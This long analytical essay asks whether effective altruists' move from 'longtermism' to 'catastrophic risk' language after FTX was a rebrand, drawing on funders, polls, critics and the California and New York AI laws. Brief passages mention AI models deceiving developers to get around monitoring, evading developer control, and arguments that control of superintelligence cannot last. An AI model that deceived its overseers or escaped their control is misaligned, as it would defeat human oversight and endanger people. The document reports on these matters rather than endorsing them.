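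Others were discussing the word as a brand. In an issue of their newsletter on longtermism, *AI takeoff, longtermism vs. existential risk, and probability discounting*, van der Merwe and Stafforini summarised Alexander's worry that it might be a worse brand without being a worse philosophy, and thought the worry valid. The journalist Matt Yglesias took the argument to a general readership in August, in Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*. Ball (2022), in *More Longtermism*, quoted an example from it in which climate change has a 0.001 percent chance of causing human extinction, and killing half of humanity immediately would cut that to 0.0001 percent. A certain kind of longtermist would do it. Killing four billion people to reduce the risk by nine in a million would seem worthwhile only to someone who counts more than about 440 trillion future people. Most readers would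 find that repellent, whatever they thought of Bankman-Fried.

MacAskill disagreed with Alexander in a reply to the post, written while the first reviews of his own book were coming in. He thought it very hard to guess which message would work without testing it, and reported tests by the research organisation Rethink Priorities in which longtermism and existential risk were about equally popular with the educated public. Of the terms for risk, "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did best, well ahead of "existential risk". MacAskill therefore knew before FTX failed that "global catastrophic risk", the term Open Philanthropy and Giving What We Can later adopted, had tested well.

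He still preferred to promote longtermism, because it was closer to what he believed. He argued that people who learn only about the danger may make the wrong choices when circumstances change. For example, people told to eat less meat for their health may replace beef with chicken. Similarly, a recruit who cares only about people alive today might decide that AI is unlikely to kill anyone and could make him immortal, and so want to build it faster.

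The FTX scandal can't have caused arguments that were published in February and April 2022. But Alexander and MacAskill were arguing about how the public would react to a word, and some of their allies already thought the word was a handicap. Torres showed in the 2022 article on effective altruists' marketing that they had been choosing names with an audience in mind for a decade. The claim about motive could therefore be true even without FTX, since "longtermism" may have been a liability because it sounded cold or odd.

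Some of the reasons had nothing to do with image. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that most high-priority work can be motivated without longtermism. For the rest, it recommends discussing concrete features of the world rather than debating the abstract theory. Open Philanthropy also dropped the opposite label, "near-termist", which nobody associated with Bankman-Fried. When it promoted Alexander Berger to co-chief executive, Karnofsky wrote in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO* that Berger's side of the work would now be called "Global Health and Wellbeing".

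### What FTX may have added

Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* dates the launch of the Longtermism Fund to August 2022, four months after Alexander had advised against the word. Fifteen months later the fund had a new name. The arguments of 2022 had evidently not persuaded the people who chose the original name, so something later changed their minds. Both the bankruptcy and the release of ChatGPT happened between the launch and the renaming.

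If the FTX scandal caused the change in wording, "longtermism" should have declined faster than "existential risk", and it did. But Alexander had advised dropping "longtermism" and keeping "existential risk", so people following his advice would have produced the same pattern without a scandal. The groups closest to FTX should also have changed first. Longview, which had money and an adviser from the Future Fund, fits. Open Philanthropy doesn't, because its money came mainly from Moskovitz, yet it renamed its team at about the same time.

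ChatGPT is at least as plausible a cause of the change in wording as FTX. Claire Zabel, who led the Open Philanthropy team that later changed its name, wrote a memo in July 2022 and published it the following June as *EA and Longtermism* (Zabel 2023). She advised people who recruit for work on existential risk to talk more about the risk and less about EA and longtermism. She worried about losing capable people who found the philosophy too abstract or too utilitarian. She also listed changes that made the direct approach more promising, including the pandemic and the progress of AI. Before publishing, she added that the point about AI had become much stronger since she wrote the memo, but she added nothing about FTX.

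FTX may have played no part in her thinking, or she may have preferred not to mention it. She did consider reputation. She listed EA's likable ideas as a reason to keep using its name, but added that its PR advantage over existential risk had shrunk a lot in the past year and might be "totally gone". Readers in June 2023 would naturally have thought of Bankman-Fried.

### What insiders said about the motive

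Barnes guessed that concerns about public relations explained the shift "almost entirely". He made none of the decisions, described himself as pretty uncertain, and didn't mention FTX, so his guess isn't a confession, though critics could quote it as one. His post is good evidence that a well-informed member saw a pattern and found the official silence odd. He wrote that the movement had cheered for longtermism when MacAskill's book came out and then essentially disowned the word, with hardly anyone admitting it.

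He also thought the new phrase left out some of the work that the old word had covered. To a longtermist, preventing extinction might mean that humanity achieves 1 percent of its potential instead of none, in which case getting from 1 percent to 100 would gain 99 times as much. Someone who works on that larger gain isn't reducing a catastrophic risk in the ordinary sense.

Michael Townsend, then a researcher at Giving What We Can, replied that his organisation's change "really was not based on PR". He had an obvious interest in defending his employer, but his denial is more credible than most. He gave a specific reason for the change. Some donors want to protect future generations, while others fear that a disaster will kill people now alive, and the charity wanted a category that both could use. He also volunteered that he found longtermism compelling and was personally disappointed to see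 people move away from it. And since the old label didn't mention longtermism, dropping it could do little for the charity's reputation.

Townsend said that the arguments in several posts Barnes had linked to, including Zabel's, were a large part of the motivation. Zabel described her memo as in the vein of Nanda's and Alexander's posts. So at least one renaming in the table can be traced back to arguments from early 2022, with no step that involves the FTX scandal.

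Zabel's answer to Barnes is less convincing. She said the change wasn't mostly about PR for her, and cited a draft she had shared in the summer of 2022. The draft is strong evidence that FTX wasn't her original reason, but very weak evidence that PR wasn't, because Alexander and MacAskill were debating which words the public preferred in those same months. She was more convincing when she said that a growing belief that powerful AI would arrive soon had moved her further towards "GCR" (global catastrophic risk).

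A researcher who posted as Vanessa objected to the idea that the new wording was for outsiders. She works on technical AI safety but isn't a longtermist, so the broader phrase describes people like her, and she expected more of them to join. Her case shows that the new phrase accurately described some of the people doing the work, as coalition language is supposed to, whatever the reasons of those who introduced it.

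One EA Forum post describes something close to what critics mean by a rebrand, and its author uses that word. The author describes going to a retreat held by a former EA group that had taken a neutral name but kept roughly the same causes. Of about 25 people there, perhaps three or four were vegetarian, where the author would once have expected around 70 percent. The guests responded to a short talk on earning to give with polite nods and a little offence. The author suggests several possible reasons for the wider trend, including the speed of AI progress and a wish to cut ties with the past after FTX. But the author says the retreat story is partly fictional, so it illustrates one person's impression rather than documenting a real case. Even if the story were accurate, it would be evidence against the idea that only the name had changed, because the guests had changed too.

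### The $88,240 grant and the polls

Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $88,240 to Rethink Priorities for experiments on how the public responds to "different branding strategies" within effective altruism and longtermism. This is the strongest evidence of an interest in image, since the funder published the grant under its own name and stated its purpose plainly. It proves that Open Philanthropy thought the question worth funding, but not that anyone used the answers to choose a name. A funder that wanted to hide its interest in branding would have described the grant more vaguely.

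The experiments were probably too late to guide the renamings of 2023. That November, David Moss of Rethink Priorities told Barnes that he knew of no study that directly tested whether the new wording was better for public relations. Moss said that the tests MacAskill had cited were not designed for that purpose and that results in this area were often surprising. He was also seeking funding to run such a study. Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, a public funding proposal, similarly said that people had argued about these labels largely from speculation, and promised to publish the findings.

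Rethink Priorities published a set of such experiments on 7 November 2024, though it is unclear whether the $88,240 paid for them. Longtermism consistently did worse than the alternatives. The public quite liked "global catastrophic risk reduction", and liked specific causes such as AI safety and pandemic preparedness better than broad ideas such as EA. One of the researchers suggested two possible reasons for longtermism's poor results, neither involving Bankman-Fried: people might dislike "isms", or might have reacted to a description of longtermism that mentioned effects "hundreds or thousands of years away".

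*Pulse 2024*, a separate survey of 4,890 American adults conducted between July and September 2024, suggests that few Americans had the scandal in mind. Few respondents had heard of people and organisations connected with EA, such as MacAskill or GiveWell. Among those who passed a strict test of having heard of EA, 51 percent felt positively about it and 38 percent negatively. On a looser test the figures were 70 and 22 percent. The better-informed group was less favourable, perhaps because it included more people who had followed the trial, but even in that group more people felt positively than negatively. Most people who disliked "longtermism" in the experiments had probably never connected it with FTX, so the word would have been a handicap even without the scandal. But legislators and reporters do read about scandals, and a poll of the general public can't rule out that an organisation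 changed its name with them in mind.

### Whether anyone hid the reason

Barnes proposed a rule that it is probably wrong to persuade people to do something for one reason when you want them to do it for another and don't tell them.

Open Philanthropy's renamed team says on its web page that it wants more people to work on preventing catastrophes, but gives no reason there for the new name. Zabel gave her reasons on the EA Forum under her own name, in a post that she said was not an official position. A student who applies for a grant may never see the post, but reading it probably wouldn't change what she does, since its main message is that people who care about existential risk needn't care about EA. The team's page also prints its old name in full, with both "Effective Altruism" and "Longtermism" in it. The team failed to explain the change to outsiders, but it didn't mislead them. Zabel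 considered the new approach more honest. She felt it was "a bit dicey" to introduce people to EA in general while expecting them to end up working on existential risk, a practice close to the bait-and-switch that Weiss-Blatt alleged.

A reason can also be sincere without being the only one. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy said it was renaming its AI programme to reflect the programme's full scope and to correct the impression that it opposed technology. In a footnote it added that it liked to say what it was for, and that the new name was shorter. Sacks was attacking Anthropic for "fearmongering" that month, and a funder of AI safety might well have had such attacks in mind. If so, Open Philanthropy left out the politics but acknowledged its concern about image. It also said that the vast majority of the money still went to preventing catastrophe and that its priorities had not changed.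 A reader who took the stated reasons as complete would still have understood what the programme did.

Giving What We Can's reason is more troublesome, even though I see no sign of bad faith in it. 

Townsend said the charity would be happy to recommend projects in this category that make sense only from a longtermist perspective. A $10 million shelter for 1,000 people, with a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever being needed, would save one living person on average. By the figures in Alexander's post, the same money could save about 2,300 people through the kind of charities GiveWell recommends. A longtermist might still choose the shelter, because 1,000 survivors could rebuild civilisation. A donor who gave to "reducing global catastrophic risks" because she feared for her children would have paid for something she didn't want. The charity could avoid misleading her by saying which recommendations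 depend on longtermism.

The same problem affects the pitch that Nanda and Alexander recommended. Arepo, another commenter on Barnes's post, called it very misleading to warn people that AI could kill them and everyone they know if the speaker takes seriously only those disasters that leave almost nobody alive. A catastrophe that spared one person in 10,000 would leave about 800,000 survivors, but it would almost certainly kill the listener. She would want it prevented, and might assume that the speaker did too. Alexander had partly anticipated this, writing that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so, but he didn't ask the same of fundraisers or recruiters.

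The Longtermism Fund became the Emerging Challenges Fund, but donors got no explanation for the new name. Giving What We Can says that it wrote to previous donors on 28 November 2023, and that the transition and renaming made no material difference to the fund's grants. Its *Emerging Challenges Fund* says the charity stopped handling the fund's communications so that it could judge Longview's grants more impartially. That is a sensible reason for stepping back, but it doesn't explain why "longtermism" was dropped from the name. Critics may reasonably suspect embarrassment, though the explanation could also be missing because nobody thought the name important.

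The fund's description still referred to safeguarding "the long-term future of humanity", so the renaming did not hide its purpose or the belief behind it. When Longview Philanthropy announced in 2026 that it was closing the fund, it said it had launched the fund in August 2022 to support work on "extreme risks from emerging technologies". That sentence leaves out the original name, the Longtermism Fund, but Giving What We Can's page still gives it near the top.

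## Did the beliefs and the funding stay the same?

Giving What We Can and Open Philanthropy have both volunteered that little changed besides their names. In saying so, they partly concede the continuity claim, but their statements cover only what they fund. A donor who had stopped believing in longtermism could still fund most of the same work, so evidence that the belief survived would have to come from projects that only a longtermist would support.

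### What only a longtermist would fund

A donor who counts only people now alive and a longtermist, who also counts future people, can both have a reason to fund the same project. Suppose it costs $80 million and cuts the risk of human extinction by one in a million. The first donor expects it to save 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, at $10,000 each. *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill 2021) gives 10¹⁴ as the number of future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts a million years, with ten billion lives per century. A million years is roughly how long a typical mammalian species lasts. (The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper reaches the same number from a 0.1 percent chance that humanity survives for a billion years.) If each of those lives counts as much as a present one, the longtermist expects the project to save 100 million lives at 80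 cents each.

If the same $80 million cut the risk by only one in ten billion, the project would save less than one expected life among people alive today, at a cost of $100 million per life. If 10¹⁴ future people are included, it would save 10,000 expected lives at $8,000 each. Only a longtermist might pay for this.

Whether both donors would fund the better project depends on what else they could do with the money. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of about $4,000 for saving a life with antimalarial bednets. At that price, $80 million would save 20,000 people, so a donor who counts only the living should buy bednets unless the project cuts extinction risk by at least 2.5 in a million. The longtermist needs a cut of only two in ten billion. She would narrowly reject the weaker project too, but would accept it if she gave much weight to the larger populations that Greaves and MacAskill also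 consider. The two donors' thresholds differ by a factor of more than 10,000, and only the longtermist prefers a project to bednets if its effect falls between them.

Governments accept much lower cost-effectiveness, because they routinely pay far more than $10,000 to save a life. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis therefore justifies much more spending on catastrophes, even if future generations don't matter. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their probabilities for the next century mostly from Toby Ord: 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17 percent per century, or 1.85 percent per decade. Since at least 5 billion out of at most 9 billion people would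 die, on these estimates the average American has about a 1 percent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

The argument doesn't require longtermism but, like Brennan's reply to Torres, it depends on the forecast. By the same method, Ord's 10 percent estimate for AI alone gives each American about a 0.6 percent chance of death per decade. Someone who thinks Ord's estimate is a hundred times too high would get 0.006 percent, far below the risk from cars.

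The case is closer for private donors. In the comments on *Talking about longtermism isn't very important*, someone writing as Shulman's co-author said that, on the more optimistic of their calculations, reducing existential risk saves a present person's life for about $9,000, while malaria prevention would save about two people for the same money. Another commenter thought this was clearly wrong, arguing that if an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, about $26 billion in today's money, cut the risk by one percentage point, it would save 80 million expected lives at $325 each. The estimates differ by a factor of nearly 30 because there is hardly any evidence of how much risk a given sum removes.

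Ian David Moss of the Effective Institutions Project told Barnes that, in his organisation's rough estimates, preventing catastrophes was hard to beat even when the estimates covered only the next ten years. The comparison left out animals, and he said it requires some tolerance for wide uncertainty.

A few people do need longtermism to oppose extinction. One commenter on the forum post pointed out that some effective altruists expect the near future to contain more suffering than happiness, mainly because of farmed and wild animals. For them, the only good reason to keep humanity going is that the distant future might be much better. If one of them tells a legislator only that AI could kill everyone in the room, she leaves out her reason for opposing extinction. But most people who fear extinction don't need longtermism to oppose it.

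### What happened to the longtermist projects

Shulman and Thornley use the term "pure longtermist goods" for things that do little for people alive today but improve humanity's long-term prospects. Their main example is refuges to help civilisation recover from a disaster. When Barnes worried about the change of wording in 2023, he listed others, including "patient philanthropy" (investing money now to give more later), research on which global problems matter most, institutional reform, and attempts to improve civilisation's trajectory. He expected the new language to bring more money to work on AI and pandemics, at the expense of projects like these. If funders did abandon them, priorities changed along with the name, and the continuity claim is partly false.

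The best public evidence comes from the renaming of Open Philanthropy's AI programme in October 2025. Open Philanthropy said that its priorities would not change, that the "vast majority" of its AI work would remain on catastrophic risk, and that it was not leaving any area of grantmaking. It would keep supporting technical safety research, AI policy, and the training of people for both, and its existing calls for proposals would stay open and unchanged. These commitments are evidence that the funding continued, but not that the beliefs did, because a donor who cares only about living people could endorse all of them.

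On LessWrong, Open Philanthropy also said it was "potentially interested" in work on "better futures", which aims to make the long-run future excellent, not just to ensure that there is one. *Talking about longtermism isn't very important* singled this out as the kind of work that probably does need longtermism. So nearly three years after FTX failed, the largest funder in the field was considering the kind of project that Barnes had feared for.

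Open Philanthropy also said one could describe some of this work as "mitigating the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", but thought a plainer programme name would serve its audiences better. The rejected phrase is close to the part of Bostrom's definition of existential risk that concerns lost potential, so the old concept evidently still made sense to the people who chose the new name. But an interest in this work does not show that Open Philanthropy funded it, and better futures could also mean faster medical research, which would benefit people alive today.

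The announcement gives no amounts or percentages, and its promise of unchanged priorities applies to a renaming in 2025, not to the whole period since the bankruptcy. Even a complete list of grants from 2021 to 2026 would not prove what the funders believe.

Most AI safety grants might appeal both to a donor concerned about her children and to one concerned about 10¹⁴ future people. A grant to study how models deceive their operators, for example, looks the same from either donor. A change in the list of grants might also reflect what Moskovitz was willing to fund rather than what the staff believed.

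The purely longtermist projects may never have received much money, in which case there was little to cut. Arepo complained to Barnes that longtermists had long concentrated on extinction and neglected trajectory changes, mostly just because trajectory changes are hard to think about. Another effective altruist suggested in the forum discussion that longtermists should concentrate on extinction while there are still cheap ways to reduce the risk, perhaps for a few decades, and only then turn to stranger projects. A fully committed longtermist who followed that advice might fund no refuges or patient philanthropy now. A lack of such grants would therefore be only weak evidence that longtermism had died out, although finding some would be good evidence that it had survived.

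Longtermists also disagree about how long the list of priorities should be. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, argue that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism. A more expansive form would support much more investment in longtermist priorities, and they reach no firm conclusion about which form is more plausible. A donor who holds the minimal form could quickly run out of projects that other people wouldn't also fund.

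How a funder divides its money among catastrophic risks might be more revealing. Imagine a funder that sees a 1 percent chance of a plague that kills half of humanity and a 0.1 percent chance of an AI disaster that kills everyone. Counting only people alive today, the plague is five times as bad, with 40 million expected deaths against 8 million. If humanity would recover from the plague, and 10¹⁴ future people also count, the AI disaster is about 2,500 times as bad. A funder that accepted these estimates and spent nearly everything on preventing the AI disaster would have shown that it was longtermist, whatever it called the programme.

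Real disasters don't divide so neatly. A commenter, titotal, told Barnes that a virus that kills half the world is much easier to imagine than one that reaches every bunker and remote village. Another, Pablo, replied that a disaster leaving only a few thousand survivors might still destroy humanity's potential, because such a small population would remain vulnerable for a long time. A longtermist who agrees with Pablo has reason to spend money on preventing very large plagues that would leave survivors too, which makes her harder to distinguish from people who aren't longtermists.

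Open Philanthropy told LessWrong that its priorities differ from those of someone who thinks losing control of AI "overwhelmingly dominates" every other risk and benefit. Its general announcement also mentioned misuse, accidents and drastic social change. This counts against the suspicion that it cares only about extinction by rogue AI, but a longtermist could worry about any of these dangers if the damage might last.

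Policy recommendations are an even poorer guide to belief than grants. Shulman and Thornley advise longtermists to commit in politics to whatever policy ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports. They think the longtermist argument "overshoots" because it would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on the present generation for tiny reductions in existential risk, which voters would never accept. They argue that a policy based on cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much and be democratically acceptable. A longtermist who takes this advice will argue for the same laws as a colleague who has never thought about the distant future. Shulman and Thornley published the advice in a book called *Essays on Longtermism* and want longtermists to keep making the case for their view openly, which counts against any critic who calls this approach a disguise.

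There is fairly good evidence that priorities stayed the same, and most of it comes from the organisations that critics accuse. Open Philanthropy's beliefs probably stayed the same too, given its interest in better futures, but the grants can't prove that.

### Fifty people or eight billion

While funders were renaming their programmes, two American states wrote "catastrophic risk" into law and set the threshold very far below extinction. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies the term to a foreseeable and material risk that one of the most powerful AI models will contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of the following:

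- giving expert-level help to someone making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition, with the same threshold and kinds of incident. An earlier version, *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, used a less grave term, "critical harm", and a higher threshold of 100 people. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, which brought key definitions into line with California's, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

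| Source | Term | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| State of California and New York State Senate | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| State of New York, earlier version | Critical harm | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
| Shulman and Thornley | Global catastrophe | At least 5 billion deaths |
| Bostrom | Existential risk | Extinction, or permanent loss of humanity's potential |

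Fifty-one people are about one in every 157 million people in the world. An event can also be a catastrophe in the legal sense without hurting anyone, for example if an AI system steals more than $1 billion without human supervision. A state senator and a philosopher could therefore agree that AI poses a "catastrophic risk" while one was thinking of about 50 victims and the other of most of humanity.

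The laws also affect how companies use the term. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that sets thresholds for when a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Company thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, and the same capability might lead to 60 deaths or to billions. The California and New York legislatures have now defined how much harm counts as catastrophic, which partly answers Khlaaf and West's complaint that developers left "catastrophe" undefined. But each company still decides which capabilities would make that much harm possible.

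The low threshold could reflect a real widening of scope, in which "catastrophic" has come to mean what an ordinary legislator would mean by it. People can want to prevent an attack that kills 51 people without holding any theory about future generations, and if the law applied only to extinction, no one would ever have an incident to report.

On the other reading, the threshold is lower but the purpose is the same. The precautions that keep a model from evading its developer's control protect 51 people and 8 billion people alike, so a longtermist loses nothing by accepting the smaller number. The list of qualifying incidents supports this reading. If a powerful model that helps to dispatch ambulances sent them to the wrong addresses by mistake during a heatwave and 60 people died, neither law would count this as a catastrophe, because the model made no weapon, committed none of the listed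 crimes and remained under control. The laws also leave out harms that build up one victim at a time, including discrimination. The harms they do cover closely match the three dangers that Silva and Oduro found in company frameworks.

Both states also require developers to report certain warning signs. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody has been harmed, when this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. This rule makes most sense to people who worry about something much worse than the incident itself. California's legislature listed loss of control among its reasons, along with hacking and biological attacks.

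But legislators may have left out ambulances because other rules already cover them. New York's act expressly adds its duties to those under other laws. Most of the people who voted for these bills were also not longtermists, so the statutes are poor evidence of what longtermists believe. The definitions show that "catastrophic risk" can now refer to something far smaller than extinction. To show that longtermists' concerns had widened, a defender would need to find them funding work on accidents like the ambulance one, which could kill dozens of people but could never lead to human extinction.

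### Supporters who were never longtermists

The continuity claim is about people who held certain beliefs before FTX failed, and many people who now warn of catastrophe did not. Hinton and Bengio are the best known, and the safety researcher who posted as Vanessa is a less famous example. Barnes asked her whether an impartial donor who gave no credence to longtermism would do more good by funding work on AI than by helping animals or the global poor. She said yes, and added that the case also works for people who aren't impartial, because a disaster that killed nearly everyone would kill most of whatever group they care about. Even a nationalist, whose values are far from those of effective altruism, could support AI safety on those grounds.

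Critics answer that such people have adopted the longtermists' framework, whether or not they use the name. Gebru argued this about Bengio in a May 2023 tweet, quoted in People of Color in Tech's *Tech Elite’s AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists* (2023). She wrote that he had "decided to FULLY align himself with the #TESCREAL bundle", and pointed to his writing about "rogue AI" and his prominent citations of people like Bostrom. The article added that Bengio had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter for a six-month pause in AI development, which it described as rooted in longtermism.

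This is thin evidence of a conversion. Bostrom wrote an influential book on how a machine might escape human control, so anyone writing on that subject is likely to cite him, including people who reject his views on population and are disgusted by his remarks on race. The pause letter had many signatories, and someone might want a pause because they fear for their grandchildren or their job. *People of Color in Tech* defines longtermism as the view that present lives are unimportant compared with protecting humanity's future, and citing Bostrom doesn't commit Bengio to that view.

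Gebru could make a better argument from where the ideas came from. Longtermists paid for much of the early research on rogue AI, and their writings made it a respectable subject. One commenter on the forum post, who thinks longtermism is still worth talking about, found it hard to explain Open Philanthropy's work on AI and pandemics except as largely the result of writing about longtermism. The commenter also believed that this writing had significantly influenced most of the leading technical researchers. In her memo on recruitment, Zabel wrote that a surprisingly large share of the people doing valuable work on existential risk had come to it through EA. She knew relatively few people working full-time on AI or biosecurity who had been drawn in by concern about existential risk alone, though she noted when the memo was published that this had been truer in 2022 than in 2023.

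Hinton and Bengio joined a discussion that longtermists had done a great deal to start. That shows some continuity, but it is weak evidence that the two men share the longtermists' philosophy, because people often accept a conclusion without accepting the argument that first led others to it.

The newcomers may make the continuity claim less true over time. Barnes worried that recruits who had heard only about catastrophe would not reconsider their work if the case for it failed, because nobody had taught them to compare causes impartially. Zabel conceded that the goals of people who simply want to prevent existential risk might diverge from those of effective altruists. She imagined a case in which the wellbeing of digital minds (AI systems that can suffer or flourish) mattered more than preventing AI from acting against human wishes, and the two aims conflicted. A longtermist might then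 want to give such systems more freedom, while a colleague who had joined to protect her family would want to keep them under control.

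## Did any critic change position?

Hinton and Bengio came to fear a catastrophe from AI, but neither had first attacked the people who already feared one. A critic who changed position would be better evidence of persuasion, because he would have had to give up a stated objection. Someone might have changed position in two ways. The new wording may have won over some people who disliked the old, so that someone who dismissed talk of "existential risk" listened to talk of "catastrophic risk". Or the charge of rebranding may have changed someone's opinion of AI safety, most likely for the worse.

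### What would count

Documenting a change of mind requires a named person, dated statements from before and after, and the person's own reason for the change. Suppose a columnist writes in 2023 that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, and in 2026 supports a law on testing AI models. If she says the phrase "catastrophic risk" made her see that the law was about pathogens, the wording changed her mind. If she says she read about AI agents breaking into a company's network, an event did. Nobody could tell which it was without her explanation. The 2023 column is also needed, because she might remember herself as more sceptical than she was.

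To show that the charge changed anyone's position, we would need someone who was undecided about AI safety or sympathetic to it, heard the charge, and said it made a difference. An opponent who adds the charge to his other arguments has not changed position. David Sacks, for example, accused Anthropic of fearmongering in October 2025, a month before he used Weiss-Blatt's map of EA funding against the whole field.

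A critic's silence is not evidence for or against a change of position, since she may have stopped writing about longtermism because she changed her mind or because another subject interested her more.

### The named critics

Besides Torres, Gebru and Weiss-Blatt, the obvious critics to consider are the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) treats both the promises and the fears about superhuman AI as hype. Paris Marx, who hosts the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, joined the argument in September 2026, when the news site Zeteo ran a pair of opposing essays. In a note above the first, Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, the editor described Marx as sceptical of warnings about the end of humanity.

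| Critic | Earlier position | Latest position, 2025 or 2026 | Reason given | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torres | September 2022: superintelligence could cause extinction, so research should slow or pause | Late 2025: uncontrollable superintelligence would probably kill everyone, so ban it permanently | Nobody could keep such a system under control for long | Harder line on AI; still hostile to "AI safety" |
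| Gebru | November 2022: EA promotes a dangerous brand of AI safety | Not checked | Not checked | Open |
| Bender and Hanna | 2025: fear of superhuman AI is part of the hype | Not checked after the book | Not checked | Open |
| Weiss-Blatt | 2024: EA used poverty relief as bait | By November 2025: the movement against AI risk is "top down" | Her count of the grants | No change by then; 2026 not checked |
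| Marx | Not checked | September 2026: sceptical of extinction warnings | None in the editor's note | Open |

"Not checked" means the critic may or may not have changed position. The table therefore shows only that none of its entries documents a critic being persuaded by the new wording, and it can't show that no critic changed position.

### Torres on extinction and a ban

Torres shares more views with the people they attack than the tone of the attacks suggests. By the start of September 2022, Torres had published an opinion article in the Washington Post, which Tangermann covered in *Historian Warns That AI Is Likely to Cause Human Extinction*. Torres imagined a superintelligence that is ordered to establish world peace and launches every nuclear weapon on the planet, reasoning that there can be no war without people. Torres wrote that research on AI "must slow down, or even pause", and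 that governments should impose the pause if researchers would not. This was shortly before Torres's Salon article on how longtermists marketed themselves and two months before FTX failed, so neither the scandal nor the vocabulary that followed it can have caused Torres's fear.

Three years later, Torres reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book in the Truthdig article *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics*. Torres agreed with them that an uncontrollable superintelligence "would probably annihilate everyone on Earth by default", but doubted that anyone was close to building one. Torres now wanted a permanent ban.

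Torres's reason was that control cannot last. Torres borrowed an analogy from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who says that a system that rewrites its own code indefinitely would need a "perpetual safety device", which is as hopeless as a perpetual motion machine. If people had a constant 1 percent chance of losing control each year, they would have a 63 percent chance of losing it within a century. But if the chance started at 1 percent and halved every year, the total would never reach 2 percent. So annihilation is inevitable only if safety methods can't keep improving fast enough. Yudkowsky and Soares think the problem can be solved in principle, but Torres finds their reasons unconvincing.

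Calling for a permanent ban is different in substance from calling for a pause, and Torres's argument for the ban doesn't depend on wording. But Torres didn't describe this as a change of mind, and may already have favoured a ban in 2022 while asking newspaper readers for something milder.

Torres sounded less worried elsewhere in 2025. In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) described a machine that kills everybody within a week, but endorsed neither the scenario nor the arguments behind it. Torres claimed to be "quite skeptical" of the doomers and called *AI 2027*, a much-discussed forecast of how superintelligence could lead to catastrophe, mostly science-fiction speculation. Most of this is consistent with the review. Someone who thinks superintelligence would have a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, but only a 1 percent chance of existing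 this century, puts the risk of extinction from it this century below 1 percent. Some tension remains, because Torres did not endorse the doomers' arguments in the paper but accepted an important conclusion of theirs in the review.

The same article explains why Torres can share the fear and still reject longtermism. Torres holds what they call an "equivalence view", on which extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Defenders of a "further-loss view", including many longtermists, also count the loss of humanity's future. The views differ most when nobody dies early. If everyone freely chose to have no children, Torres would see nothing bad in the species ending, whereas the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes".

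Torres therefore wants to prevent extinction for the sake of people who are alive, or who will be. The plain message that Nanda and Alexander recommended, that AI could kill you and everyone you know, should appeal to Torres, who nevertheless still objects to the people delivering it. In the Truthdig review, Torres accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of using concern about "AI safety" as cover for a transhumanist programme, and says that even their use of the word "extinction" is misleading. Scholars distinguish "terminal extinction", in which our species dies out, from "final extinction", in which it also leaves no posthuman descendants. According to Torres, Yudkowsky and Soares care only about the second, while their readers naturally think of the first.

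Torres has some evidence for this. The book says that humanity could still decide not to build superintelligence, but in a footnote to a 2024 report, the authors' own institute wrote that failing to build it "someday would be tragic". Torres also quotes Yudkowsky as saying that he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to get superintelligences that care about each other and have fun, though he added that this isn't the choice we face. The institute published its footnote, but someone who read only the book could well miss this belief. That makes little difference for now, because the reader and the authors want the same halt. If somebody announced a safe design, the authors would want to build it and the reader might not.

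Torres once changed position in a way that meets the standard, but it was a move away from the movement, nearly three years before FTX went bankrupt. Torres told Midlane in *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* that they had been a true believer and had worked as a research assistant on Ray Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. They then spent three or four months at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, came away feeling that something wasn't right, and first criticised longtermism in public at the end of 2019. Asked in 2025 whether anything in these ideologies was valuable, Torres said that longtermists had perhaps made it more acceptable to care about humanity's long-term future, but that what they get wrong is much more profound.

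### Marshall, The Economist and Brandes

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic among millions of people who had just learned that AI researchers routinely put the odds of a catastrophe at 10 or 20 percent, and sometimes far higher.

Josh Marshall, who founded the political site Talking Points Memo, admitted that he lacked the knowledge to judge the danger of AI. It bothered him that so many of the people warning about it came from effective altruism, rationalism and longtermism, whose popular versions he considered a mix of "absurd and nonsensical ideas". He had also read that Coxon spent his formative years among London's rationalists. All this gave him "a lot of pause", but he would not conclude from the absurdity of the ideas that AI is fine.

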